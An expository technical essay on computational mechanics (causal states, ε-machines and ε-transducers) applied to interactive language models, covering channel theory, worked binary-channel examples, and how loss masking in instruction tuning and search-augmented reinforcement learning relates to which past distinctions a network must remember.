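# Epsilon-transducers and input-output computational mechanics for interactive and agentic language models

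## Causal states of a process that is only observed

Computational mechanics is a theory of prediction for random sequences. It comes from physics, where it refined methods for identifying chaotic dynamics in turbulent fluids, according to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017). Its central problem is how much of a sequence's past an observer must remember to predict the future as well as possible. The solution is to group together pasts that give the same probabilities for everything that can follow. Each group is called a *causal state*.

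Researchers now use computational mechanics to explain what happens inside language models, which also make predictions, using the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). But physicists built the theory for an observer who watches a sequence without influencing it, whereas a chatbot's replies change what the user types next. A model that calls tools, such as a search engine, receives results that exist only because it requested them. In reinforcement learning, where training rewards some outputs over others, the model's actions produce the data it learns from. It is still unknown whether the causal states of an observed sequence describe such systems, and what must replace them if they don't.

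### Processes, pasts and causal states

A *process* is a random sequence of symbols …y₋₁ y₀ y₁…, specified by the probability of every finite string. The basic theory requires the process to be *stationary*, which means that a given string has the same probability at every position in the sequence. Most treatments also assume that it is *ergodic*, which means that the string frequencies in a single run approach the true probabilities as the run gets longer. A process can be stationary without being ergodic. For example, if someone picks one of two differently biased coins at random and then tosses it forever, the probabilities are the same at every position, but a single run only shows how the chosen coin behaves.

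Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, gave the theory its proofs. They start from the set of all possible pasts and sort it by one rule, the causal equivalence relation. Two pasts are equivalent exactly when

P(future | past) = P(future | past′) for every possible future.

Two pasts belong to the same causal state when futures of every length have the same probabilities after both. If two pasts give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for the one after it, they belong to different states.

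The *ε-machine* of a process consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving between them as each symbol appears. It is *unifilar*, meaning that the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state. If two pasts give equal probabilities to every future, this includes the futures that begin with, say, a 1. Dividing these probabilities by the probability of the 1, which is also equal for both pasts, gives equal probabilities for what comes after it, so both pasts lead to the same next state. An observer who knows the current state can therefore update it with each new symbol and discard the older ones.

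Two entropies summarise the machine. The entropy of a set of probabilities p is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. The *entropy rate* is the average uncertainty about the next symbol given the whole past or, equivalently, the causal state. The *statistical complexity* is the entropy of the probabilities with which the process visits each causal state, and it measures how much the observer has to remember. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no other grouping of the pasts predicts better than the causal states, and that any grouping that predicts equally well has at least as large a statistical complexity. A grouping that matches the causal states in both prediction and complexity is the same grouping, except possibly for pasts with probability zero.

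The word "causal" is used here in a weak sense. Shalizi and Crutchfield adopt a probabilistic version of Hume's regular succession, which they describe as the weakest notion of causation that mathematics allows. *Causal blankets* (2020) adds that causal states are guaranteed to support counterfactual claims, about what would have happened had things been otherwise, only when the system is fully observed. Otherwise they are causal in Granger's sense, which concerns only predictive power. The difference hardly matters to an observer who only watches, but it is important to one who acts, because choosing an action means comparing what would follow from each.

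### The Golden Mean Process

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, illustrate all of this with a small example, the Golden Mean Process, which emits 0s and 1s. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 0 it is always 1.

Only the last symbol matters for the future, so there are two causal states. Call the pasts that end in 1 state A and the pasts that end in 0 state B. From A, a 1 leads back to A and a 0 leads to B, each with probability 1/2. From B, a 1 leads to A with certainty. In the long run the process enters B only from A, on half of its visits there, so B must be half as common as A. That gives probabilities of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, and the statistical complexity is

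−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

The entropy rate follows from the same two numbers. In A the next symbol is a fair coin toss, worth one bit, and in B there is no uncertainty at all, so the average is 2/3 of a bit per symbol. (Barnett and Crutchfield print 0.918 here as well. That looks like a slip, since their own formula for the entropy rate gives 2/3.)

An observer might remember the last two symbols instead of one. The possible pairs are 01, 10 and 11, and each occurs a third of the time, so this memory requires log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits (a derivation). The extra memory does not improve prediction, because pasts ending in 01 and in 11 have the same distribution over futures, and the causal equivalence relation merges them.

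In some processes, though, no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to determine the causal state. In the Even Process, another of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples, 1s come only in blocks of even length between 0s. To predict the process, an observer needs to remember only whether the current run of 1s has odd or even length so far, but that run may have started arbitrarily far back.

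### Hidden states and beliefs

Much of the work on neural networks starts instead from a mechanism that generates the data. A *hidden Markov model* has a set of *hidden states* s. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The observer sees only the symbols, but can form a *belief state* b, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

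Bayes' rule says how a new symbol changes the belief. Write T⁽ʸ⁾ for the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting y and moving to state j, starting from state i. Then, in the form that Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use,

b′ = b T⁽ʸ⁾ / (b T⁽ʸ⁾ **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The numerator combines the old belief with the chance that each state would produce y, and the denominator, which is the probability of seeing y at all, makes the new belief add up to one.

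One example is a model with two hidden states, U and V. From U it always emits a 1, then stays in U or moves to V with equal probability. From V it either emits a 1 and stays, or emits a 0 and moves to U, again with equal probability. Before seeing any data, an observer assigns each state probability 1/2, the fraction of time the model spends there. If the observer then sees a 1, the model can be in U only if it started there and stayed, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. It can be in V if it moved from U or stayed in V, each with probability 1/4, for a total of 1/2. The probability of seeing a 1 is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, and dividing by it gives the observer's new belief of 1/3 for U and 2/3 for V.

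We can derive the causal states and statistical complexity of this example. A 0 tells the observer that the mechanism is now in U. Each 1 after that makes V more likely, and the probability of U runs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Each of these beliefs gives a different probability for the next symbol, so each is a separate causal state. The mechanism has only two hidden states, which are equally common and so require one bit of memory, but its ε-machine has infinitely many states and a statistical complexity of about 2.71 bits. This happens because the mechanism is not unifilar. After it emits a 1 from U, it could be in either state, so the observer has to track the probability of each. Shai and colleagues stress the general point that prediction takes more than generation does, because even someone who knows the mechanism exactly still has to work out which state it is in.

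For a stationary process, the causal states correspond to the beliefs that an observer keeps returning to. In *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Riechers, a co-founder of the research organisation Simplex, says he considers belief updating more basic than causal states for neural networks, because it does not require stationarity.

### Why next-token prediction seems to fit

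Developers pretrain a language model by showing it text and scoring the probability it gave to each token that came next. The score, cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log₂ of that probability, in bits. On a stationary process, the lowest loss any predictor can reach is the entropy rate, so the training objective and the theory have the same optimum.

The chain rule of probability largely reconciles next-token training with a theory about the whole future. The probability of a long continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so a predictor that gives the correct next-token probabilities at every point also gives the correct probabilities for the whole future. Riechers cites Filan for this point, as a corollary of Shalizi and Crutchfield's results.

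A process from Shai and colleagues shows why a predictor may need to distinguish pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, and the observer does not know where in the cycle the text began. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after seeing either 01 or 10. But 01 can only be the fixed pair, so the random bit comes next and the symbol after that is certainly 0. After 10, the symbol two steps ahead is 0 with probability only 1/4 (derived from the process definition). A model that merged the two pasts would predict the next symbol just as well, but would predict the following one less accurately.

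Some evidence suggests that trained networks keep such distinctions. Shai and colleagues found belief states in the activations of small transformers, and *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the finding to six open-source language models. In the later study, the researchers generated sequences of 20,000 symbols from hidden Markov models and gave them to the language models, so the language models' predictions did not affect which symbols came next.

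Ordinary text fits the theory less neatly. It comes as discrete symbols in discrete steps, as the theory requires, but documents have beginnings, so their statistics shift with position. A text that starts in Portuguese also mostly stays in Portuguese, so no single document samples the whole process, much as with the two coins. Shalizi and Crutchfield thought that most of their results would extend formally to non-stationary processes, but were unsure how much content the extensions would have. A real network also has limited memory and can only approximate the optimal predictor. These are problems of degree, and researchers can work on them while still assuming that the observer does not influence the process.

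### The passive-observer assumption

The difficulty with chat is of another kind. Suppose a predictor has received the symbols y₁…y_t and has emitted outputs a₁…a_t of its own, such as forecasts or sampled tokens. The *passive-observer assumption* is that its outputs do not affect the data it goes on to receive:

P(y_{t+1} | y₁…y_t ; a₁…a_t) = P(y_{t+1} | y₁…y_t)

for every history and every choice of outputs. The semicolon means that someone sets the outputs to these values, whatever the predictor would have emitted if left alone. Without that proviso the equation would be too easy to satisfy. The outputs of a deterministic predictor are a function of the history, so merely observing them adds no information, even in the middle of a conversation.

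Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that the predictor's outputs do not affect the process, but they do not list this among the restrictions of their theory. The closest restriction they list is that prediction may draw only on the process's own past, which limits the information the predictor uses but not what its outputs can affect. The assumption is implicit in their definition of a process, which fixes the probabilities of all strings before any predictor is introduced. They come closest to stating it in an appendix on decision theory, where they describe their problem as one in which the only available actions are predictions. They also remark there that one can easily construct tasks on a time series for which the best rule of behaviour does not use the causal states at all.

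Pretraining satisfies the assumption by design. After the model gives its probabilities for position t+1, the training program moves on to the document's actual token, whatever the model predicted. This is why one can collect a corpus once and score any number of models on it. The assumption also holds for conversation transcripts, because a model trained to predict finished chat logs is a passive observer of somebody else's conversation.

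In a live chat, processing the user's first message is still observation, and computing probabilities for the first token of the reply is still prediction. The assumption fails when the software draws a token from those probabilities and appends it to the text that the model will process. From then on, y_{t+1} = a_t, so changing the output changes the next symbol with certainty.

When a perfect predictor runs on its own samples, its output has the same statistics as the original process, because it draws tokens from the true probabilities. A model with small errors can generate histories that the process never produces. Suppose a model of the Golden Mean Process is correct except that it gives a probability of 1/100 to a second 0 after a 0. The model loses less than 0.005 bits per symbol in predicting sequences from the process, and it never encounters the string 00 in them. When it runs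 on its own samples, it produces 00 about once every 300 symbols (derived here). A history containing 00 has probability zero under the process, so the model has to continue from a past for which the theory defines no correct prediction.

Counting only the user's messages as data, and not the model's own tokens, does not always satisfy the assumption that the process is only observed. The assumption holds if the user works through a fixed list of questions, because the messages are then the same whatever the model writes. But once the user responds to the model's reply, the next message depends on what the model wrote, and the assumption fails. Even a perfect model of past conversations does not determine what this user would have written after a different reply, because its probabilities describe the replies that earlier speakers happened to give.

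A description of a system with inputs has to distinguish input symbols from output symbols. Barnett and Crutchfield's ε-transducer does this, extending causal states to such systems. Adam Shai told Filan that this part of the theory was "so far not what we've applied to neural networks". Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) have since begun to apply it in *Beliefs in feedback*, training transformers to predict the joint behaviour of transducers whose outputs serve as each other's inputs.

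## The ε-transducer: causal states when outputs depend on inputs

An ε-machine built from a system's sequence of input-output pairs predicts both the outputs and the inputs. Because the inputs depend on whoever supplies them, the ε-machine changes when a different user takes over, even though the system stays the same. Barnett and Crutchfield's *ε-transducer* avoids this by taking the inputs as given and assigning probabilities only to the outputs.

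More than ten years before their paper, Shalizi's doctoral dissertation, *Causal Architecture, Complexity, and Self-Organization in Time Series and Cellular Automata*, had worked out causal states for transducers, which are devices that turn one quantity into another. Shalizi started with memoryless transducers, where each output depends only on the current input. Their causal states are groups of inputs that give the same probabilities for the output. In a transducer with memory, the output can depend on everything that went before, so the causal states are groups of histories. The dissertation proves that the states are optimal and unique in both cases. *Transducers* (2004), a page from Shalizi's online notebooks, explains that one can build these models from joint data on the inputs and outputs.

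### Channels

Barnett and Crutchfield define a *channel* as a collection of output processes, one for each possible input sequence. Given an entire input sequence, from the infinite past to the infinite future, the channel specifies the probability of every finite string of outputs at every position. It does not specify the probability of the input sequence itself.

A noisy wire that flips each bit independently with probability 1/4 is a channel. If the input is all 0s, each output bit is 1 with probability 1/4. If the input alternates between 0 and 1, the probability that the output bit is 1 alternates between 1/4 and 3/4. The output process is then not stationary, even though the wire flips every bit with the same probability.

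Channels therefore need a different definition of stationarity. A channel is stationary if shifting the input sequence by some number of steps shifts the output probabilities by the same number, without otherwise changing them. The inputs can vary in any way, as long as the rule connecting them to the outputs stays the same. If a stationary source drives a stationary channel and the outputs don't affect the source, the sequence of input-output pairs is also stationary, and the ordinary theory applies to it.

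The channel must also not *anticipate*. The probabilities for outputs up to a given moment may depend on the inputs up to that moment, but not on later ones:

P(outputs up to y_t | all inputs) = P(outputs up to y_t | inputs up to x_t).

The input x_t counts as arriving just before the output y_t, so a channel can respond to an input immediately. The condition that outputs do not depend on future inputs can fail if a translation is lined up word by word with the original. For example, the first English words of a translated German sentence may depend on a verb at the end of the German sentence. The problem disappears if the record includes the translator's wait, with a blank output for each German word until the translator starts to speak.

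Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, call a channel an *interface* and start it at a definite time 0 instead of in the infinite past. They prove that the interfaces that do not anticipate are exactly the ones that a step-by-step mechanism can generate. The mechanism is a transducer in a precise sense, with a set of hidden states and a fixed table of probabilities

P(emit y and move to state s′ | input x, current state s).

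A mechanism like this emits each output before the later inputs arrive, so it cannot anticipate them. Conversely, such a mechanism can implement any interface that does not anticipate later inputs, using the complete record of inputs and outputs so far as its hidden state. This record and the new input determine the probabilities for the next output, and the mechanism then adds the new pair to the record. The construction works even if the interface's rule changes over time, because the record's length gives the current step. Boyd and colleagues also find that a fixed table is as expressive as one that changes from step to step, as long as the mechanism has enough memory.

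They state the condition for systems whose past outputs do not influence later inputs. When outputs do influence later inputs, those inputs can be evidence about earlier outputs, and the equation can fail even for a system that has no access to the future.

A complete record grows forever, and much of it may be irrelevant to what comes next. The causal states determine how much of it an observer can discard.

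### Causal states of a channel

The *joint past* at time t is everything that has gone into the channel and come out of it before then. Barnett and Crutchfield count two joint pasts as equivalent exactly when

P(output future | input future, past) = P(output future | input future, past′)

for every possible output future and every possible input future. Each group of equivalent pasts is a causal state of the channel. The input future has no probability here. It is something to try out, and two pasts share a state only if they pass every such trial. If they lead to the same outputs under a million input sequences and to different outputs under one, they belong to different states, however unlikely anyone is to supply that one.

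One of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples is the feedforward NOR channel. Its inputs and outputs are bits, and its rule is

y_t = NOR(x_{t−1}, x_t),

which is 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 otherwise. If the previous input was 0, the next output is the opposite of the next input. If the previous input was 1, the next output is 0 whatever comes in. To tell these two kinds of past apart, one has to supply a 0, because a 1 produces the output 0 in both cases. After that one step the old input no longer matters. The channel therefore has two causal states, one for pasts whose last input was 0 and one for pasts whose last input was 1.

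The ε-transducer consists of the causal states and a matrix T⁽ʸ|ˣ⁾ for each combination of an output y and an input x. The entry in row i and column j is the probability, starting in state i and receiving x, of emitting y and moving to state j. For the NOR channel, with the state for a previous 0 listed first and a semicolon between the rows, the matrices are

T⁽¹|⁰⁾ = (1 0 ; 0 0)

T⁽⁰|⁰⁾ = (0 0 ; 1 0)

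T⁽⁰|¹⁾ = (0 1 ; 0 1)

T⁽¹|¹⁾ = (0 0 ; 0 0).

The single 1 in T⁽¹|⁰⁾ means that a 0 arriving after a 0 produces the output 1 and leaves the channel in the same state. The matrix T⁽¹|¹⁾ is all zeros because an input of 1 never produces an output of 1. For each input, the matrices for all outputs add up to a matrix whose rows each sum to one, since the channel always emits some output and ends in some state.

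The ε-transducer is *jointly unifilar*, which means that the current state, the input x and the output y together determine the next state. The argument for ordinary ε-machines also works here, with one extra step. The argument divides by the probability of y alone, so the extra step is to show that this probability does not depend on inputs that arrive after x. This follows from the assumption that the channel does not anticipate future inputs.

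In the NOR channel, the input is enough to determine the next state, but in other channels the next state also depends on the output. Suppose the noisy wire flips a bit with probability 1/4 if its previous output was 0 and 1/2 if it was 1. The causal state is then the previous output, so an observer who knows the current state and the new input still has to see the new output to determine the next state.

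An observer may also know a channel's hidden mechanism without knowing which hidden state it is in. The belief update from the previous section carries over, with the input selecting which matrix to use:

b′ = b T⁽ʸ|ˣ⁾ / (b T⁽ʸ|ˣ⁾ **1**).

Here the matrices describe the hidden mechanism. As with processes, a mechanism with only a few hidden states can have infinitely many causal states.

### Why no other memory does better

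Barnett and Crutchfield prove three theorems about the causal states of a channel that match those Shalizi and Crutchfield proved for processes. The theorems compare the causal states with all other ways of sorting joint pasts into groups. In each case, an observer remembers only which group the past belongs to, receives the new inputs and predicts the outputs.

The first theorem, *maximal prescience*, is that no other way of grouping pasts predicts the outputs better than the causal states do. Knowing which group a past belongs to gives no more information than knowing the whole past, so it cannot leave the outputs less uncertain on average. The causal state predicts the outputs as well as the whole past does, because all the pasts in it give the same output probabilities for every input future.

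*Minimality* means that no rival partition of pasts that predicts equally well has a smaller statistical complexity. Suppose that a group in a rival partition mixes pasts from two causal states. For some input future, the two states give different output probabilities, and the group can at best predict a weighted average, which is less accurate than using the right probabilities for each state. A rival that predicts as well as the causal states on every input future therefore cannot mix them. It can only split them into smaller pieces, and splitting never lowers the entropy.

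*Uniqueness* follows from the same argument. If a rival grouping of pasts predicts as well as the causal states and has the same complexity, it cannot split any causal state into two or more parts with positive probability, because that would raise the entropy. It must therefore be the same grouping, except possibly for pasts with probability zero.

The causal states are the smallest memory sufficient to predict a channel's outputs under every input future, but an observer who meets only some inputs may need less. For example, suppose that the Golden Mean Process, which never produces two 0s in a row, supplies the inputs to the NOR channel. The output is then always 0, and an observer can predict it perfectly without remembering anything. The causal states still distinguish a previous input of 0 from a previous input of 1 (derived here), but the distinction would improve a prediction only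 if two 0s arrived in a row. A neural network trained to predict the channel's outputs under this source alone would therefore predict no better by representing the causal states.

### Complexity depends on the inputs

How often a channel visits each of its causal states depends on its inputs, so the states have no probabilities until an input process is specified. Barnett and Crutchfield therefore define the statistical complexity C_X relative to an input process X. It is the entropy of the distribution over the channel's causal states when X supplies the inputs.

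If the input to the NOR channel is a constant stream of 1s, the previous input is always 1, so the channel stays in one state and C_X is 0 bits. If the inputs are fair coin flips, the previous input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and C_X is 1 bit. The Golden Mean Process produces 1s two thirds of the time, so it gives 0.918 bits, although the channel's output never changes. An input that alternates between 0 and 1 gives 1 bit, the same as the coin flips, although it is completely predictable (both derived here). C_X thus measures how much information about the past the channel's state holds, which can be positive even when the outputs never change or the inputs are not random.

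Barnett and Crutchfield define the *channel complexity* as the supremum of C_X over all input processes, which gives a single number that depends only on the channel. The supremum is the largest value or, if there is no largest value, the limit that the values approach. Information theory defines channel capacity similarly, by finding the input that transmits the most information. The NOR channel has two causal states, so their entropy is at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Fair coin flips as input reach this limit, so the channel complexity is 1 bit.

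Not every channel with two causal states can reach a C_X of 1 bit under a stationary, ergodic source. For example, suppose a channel outputs 0 until it receives its first 1 and then outputs 1 forever. It has two causal states, one for pasts with no 1 and one for pasts with at least one. But a stationary, ergodic source that ever produces a 1 has, with certainty, already produced one in its infinite past. The channel therefore stays in a single state under any such source, and C_X is always 0 (derived here). Because C_X assumes an infinite past, it misses the distinction between these states, which matters in a system that has just been switched on. For such a system, the list of causal states is more informative than the complexity.

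### Remembering both inputs and outputs

The state of the NOR channel depends only on the inputs, so it does not show why a joint past has to include outputs. For that, Barnett and Crutchfield have the Odd NOT channel. It counts the 1s in the input since the last 0. If the count is even, the channel copies the next input to the output, and if the count is odd, it outputs the opposite bit. Its two causal states are the two parities:

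| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | 1 | 1 | Odd |
| Odd | 0 | 1 | Even |
| Odd | 1 | 0 | Even |

An observer who sees only the inputs has to track the parity of the number of 1s since the most recent 0, because a 0 always leads to the even state and a 1 always switches the state. No fixed number of past inputs is always enough to determine the current state. If the last hundred inputs were all 1s, for example, the observer has to look back more than a hundred steps.

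The table shows that an output of 0 always leads to the even state and an output of 1 always switches the state, just as for the inputs. An observer who sees only the outputs therefore also has to look back to the last 0, which may be arbitrarily far in the past.

The last input and output together are enough to determine the channel's current state. They agree if the channel was in the even state and differ if it was in the odd state, and that earlier state and the input determine its next state. Across the four rows, the channel ends up in the odd state exactly when the last input and output were both 1.

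Barnett and Crutchfield classify channels by this kind of memory, using several versions of *Markov order*. The Markov order of a channel is the number of recent input-output pairs that is always enough to determine its causal state. Other versions count only inputs or only outputs. The Odd NOT channel has order 1 for pairs but infinite order for inputs alone or outputs alone. The table below compares it with the original noisy wire, the NOR channel and a NOR variant with the rule y_t = NOR(y_{t−1}, x_t), which uses the previous output in place of the previous input. The entries for the other channels are derived here from their rules.

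| Channel | Past inputs alone | Past outputs alone | Past pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy wire | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedforward NOR | 1 | Never enough | 1 |
| NOR with the previous output | No fixed number | 1 | 1 |
| Odd NOT | No fixed number | No fixed number | 1 |

For the feedforward NOR channel, even an infinite history of outputs may not determine the state. An input of all 1s and an input that alternates between 0 and 1 both produce only 0s, and the most recent symbol of the alternating input could be either 0 or 1. For the Odd NOT channel, however, the outputs determine the state as long as they include a 0.

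In the variant that uses its own previous output, past outputs affect later outputs. This is feedback in one sense, but it is only memory inside the channel, which the definition of a channel allows. In a closed loop, past outputs affect later *inputs*, and the channel's rule does not describe that effect.

The Odd NOT channel also shows that the input can determine which of two channels is more complex (derived here). A constant stream of 1s switches it back and forth between its states, so its C_X is 1 bit, while the NOR channel's is 0 bits. Under fair coin flips, the Odd NOT channel spends two thirds of its time in the even state and one third in the odd state, so its C_X is 0.918 bits, while the NOR channel's is 1 bit. Both channels have a channel complexity of 1 bit.

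### The joint ε-machine

When a particular source drives a channel, the input-output pairs form an ordinary process, whose ε-machine is called the *joint ε-machine*. It groups two joint pasts if they give the same probabilities for all future pairs, whereas the ε-transducer groups them if they give the same output probabilities for every input future. The joint ε-machine therefore includes the memory needed to predict the inputs, and it omits distinctions that affect only the response to inputs the source never supplies.

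The joint ε-machine can be larger than the ε-transducer. The noisy wire has no memory, so its ε-transducer has one state and a complexity of 0 bits under any input. If the Golden Mean Process supplies the inputs, the joint ε-machine needs two states and 0.918 bits, all to track the source, because the last input affects the probabilities for the next one.

The joint ε-machine can also be smaller than the ε-transducer. Suppose a memory cell takes three inputs: 0, 1 and "read". When it receives 0 or 1, it overwrites its stored bit and outputs 0. When it receives "read", it outputs the stored bit without changing it. If the source sends fair coin flips and never sends "read", the next input is always a random bit and the next output is always 0, whatever happened before. The joint ε-machine therefore has one state and a statistical complexity of 0 bits. The ε-transducer has two states, one for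 each stored bit, and C_X is 1 bit (derived here). Watching the system with this source, for however long, would not reveal that it stores anything.

Boyd and colleagues' rule for combining transducers relates the two descriptions. When one transducer's outputs serve as another's inputs, the combination is itself a transducer. Its states are pairs, one from each part, and the probability of each joint step is the product of the two separate probabilities. A source is a transducer that ignores its input, so an observer who knows the causal states of the source and the channel can predict future input-output pairs as well as possible, provided that the outputs don't affect the source. The complexity of the joint ε-machine is therefore at most the statistical complexity of the source plus C_X (derived here). It is often less, because the two states may share information. When the Golden Mean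 Process drives the NOR channel, both causal states are just the last input, so the joint complexity is 0.918 bits instead of twice that.

The difference matters for language models because pretraining on transcripts teaches a model to predict both sides of a conversation. The ideal memory for predicting every token, the users' as well as the assistant's, is the joint ε-machine of the recorded conversations. What the assistant would have written after a message those users never sent is a question about the assistant's ε-transducer. An agent faces the same kind of question about any action it has never taken.

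In simple cases, one can calculate the ε-transducer from the joint ε-machine. In a given joint state, the probability of an output given an input is the probability of the pair divided by the probability of the input. If fair coin flips drive the NOR channel, every input has probability 1/2 in every state, and the division gives the channel's matrices exactly. If the Golden Mean Process drives it, a 0 has probability zero after a 0, so the division for that input is zero by zero. The missing entry is the single 1 in T⁽¹|⁰⁾, which is the only way the channel can emit a 1 (derived here), so one cannot distinguish the NOR channel from a channel that always outputs 0 using this joint ε-machine alone.

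## Dialogue, tool calls and reinforcement learning described as channels

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a museum is open on Mondays. The model writes a call to a search tool to look up the opening hours. The tool returns a page that lists the museum as closed on Mondays, and the model tells the user. This transcript has four segments: the question x₁, the call y₁, the search result x₂ and the reply y₂.

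### Three descriptions of one transcript

The model is a channel whose inputs are the text that others supply, such as user questions and search results, and whose outputs are the tokens it samples, including those in replies and tool calls. Two transcripts belong to the same causal state of this channel if, after either one, the model would respond to any further messages and results with the same probabilities.

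The environment is a channel in the opposite direction, receiving the model's calls and replies and returning results and new messages. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) describes an AI agent's world this way, as an interface from actions to outcomes, because the agent has no other contact with the world. The memory the channel needs depends on the tools. A search engine with a fixed index returns the same page for the same query whatever came before, whereas a terminal can return the contents of a file that an earlier command created.

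The user speaks first, so the environment produces x₁ before receiving any action. Rosas and colleagues treat this as a convention for numbering steps. If each outcome comes before the action with the same number, it can depend only on actions with lower numbers.

The transcript is also one undivided stream of tokens, an ordinary process whose smallest predictor is the joint ε-machine. The chain rule of probability connects this description to the other two:

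P(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) = [P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁, y₁)] × [P(y₁ | x₁) P(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂)].

The factors in the left bracket belong to the environment and those in the right bracket to the model. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that two transducers, each taking the other's output as input, can produce any joint process of two sequences. A stream's probabilities therefore aren't enough to identify which tokens the model wrote. The chat software identifies them by putting special markers around each segment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) takes its title from the same three-way division.

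### Which tokens count in training

Taking −log₂ of the product above turns it into a sum of two losses, one for the environment's tokens and one for the model's. Pretraining minimises both. Later training stages usually apply a *loss mask*, which gives each token a weight of 1 or 0 in the loss. A token with weight 0 stays in the context, so the model can still use it to predict later tokens.

In instruction tuning, developers train a model on example replies and mask the prompts from the loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the model should learn to produce responses, not to predict what users ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that loss on prompts wastes training signal and can lead a model to memorise them. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a released model trained with user instructions and control tokens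 masked. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), however, argues that giving prompts zero weight may leave a model worse at understanding unfamiliar ones, and proposes separate adjustable weights for prompts and responses.

For agents, *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives weight 1 to the model's reasoning, tool calls and answers, and weight 0 to tool results, retrieved pages, and user and system turns. In the museum transcript, only y₁ and y₂ would get weight 1. According to the book, a model trained to predict tool results may invent them instead of calling the tool.

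Reinforcement learning uses a similar mask. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions using a search engine. The model writes its reasoning and, when it needs information, writes a query between two markers. A program detects the closing marker, runs the search and appends the results to the text, and the model then continues writing. The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the correct one. The mask excludes retrieved tokens both from the reward-based loss and from a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

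The mask follows from the chain rule (derived here). Training can change only the model's factors in the product, because the search engine doesn't depend on the network's weights. The gradient of the expected reward therefore has terms only for tokens the model sampled. Without the mask, an update would also raise the model's probability for pages that appeared in successful runs and lower it for pages in unsuccessful ones.

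Jin and colleagues tested the effect of masking retrieved text on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The mask improved the score on all seven question-answering datasets and raised the average from 0.343 to 0.431. *R1-Searcher* (2025) and *MaskSearch* (2025) also mask retrieved text, and *VerlTool* (2025) describes the practice as typical because training on tokens from outside the current model can be unstable.

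The mask doesn't always follow the boundary between inputs and outputs. In *SSRL* (2025), the model writes its own imitation search results. These are outputs, but masking them still improved performance. *R-Search* (2025) masks retrieved documents but keeps the loss on evidence that the model restates from them. Some developers score only the last reply in a conversation, which masks the model's earlier replies as well. When a Search-R1 model writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." This text is an input, despite being in the first person, because the model didn't sample it.

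### What each objective requires a network to remember

A transformer can look back at every token in its context, so it doesn't have to compress the past into a single state. Here, a transformer "remembers" the distinction between two pasts if its outputs after them differ. An objective requires a distinction if a network that ignores the distinction cannot reach the best possible loss or reward.

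Pretraining on all tokens requires a model to represent the causal states of the joint ε-machine. The transformers that Ehrlich and colleagues trained on every symbol from two interacting transducers closely met this requirement. A linear map from the network's activations reconstructed the beliefs about each transducer's hidden state almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992.

Supervised tuning on replies requires less of the network, which must distinguish two pasts only if they lead to different replies after some further inputs that occur in the training data. If every input sequence can occur, the groups of pasts it must tell apart are the causal states of whoever wrote the replies. Imitation can cause errors when that writer knew things that the transcript omits. The network has to predict what a user will ask or what a tool will return only where such expectations affect the replies.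 For example, an expert who expects a website to be down may consult a different one, so a network that imitates the expert has to track the evidence for that expectation.

The difference is easy to calculate when the Golden Mean Process supplies inputs to a channel that copies them, which Barnett and Crutchfield call the Identity Channel. Like the noisy wire, this channel has no memory, so predicting its outputs from its inputs takes 0 bits of memory. Predicting the whole transcript takes 0.918 bits, because the next input depends on whether the last pair was (0,0) or (1,1).

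The losses also reflect these requirements (derived here). A network that stores the last pair can predict the next input with an average loss of 2/3 of a bit. A network with no memory can use only the overall frequencies of 0 and 1, so its loss is 0.918 bits. Both predict the copy perfectly once they have received the input. Memory therefore lowers the loss by about 0.25 bits per pair if the loss covers all tokens, but has no effect if it covers only the outputs.

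Reinforcement learning does not require correct probabilities. A network needs to distinguish two pasts only when no single way of acting is best after both, so the amount of memory it needs depends on the reward. If an agent earns one point each time it correctly predicts the next Golden Mean symbol, no strategy beats always predicting 1, because 1 is certain after a 0 and as likely as 0 after a 1. This strategy succeeds two thirds of the time and needs no memory.

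Now suppose a wrong guess loses two points and the agent may pass for zero points. After a 0, it should still guess 1. After a 1, a guess loses half a point on average, so it should pass. The agent now has to remember the last symbol, which takes 0.918 bits, although the environment hasn't changed (both derived here).

| Objective | Tokens in the loss | Pasts the network must distinguish | Memory between steps in the copying example |
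|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All | Those that change the probabilities of any later token | 0.918 bits |
| Supervised tuning on replies | The example replies and tool calls | Those that change the replies after inputs that occur in the data | 0 bits |
| Reinforcement learning with tool results masked | The model's own replies and tool calls | Those that call for different actions | 0 bits if the reward is for copying |

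The last row leaves out the penalty for moving away from a reference model. With that penalty, the best policy balances the reward against the reference model's probabilities, so it generally keeps the reference model's distinctions (derived here).

### Networks can store more than the minimum

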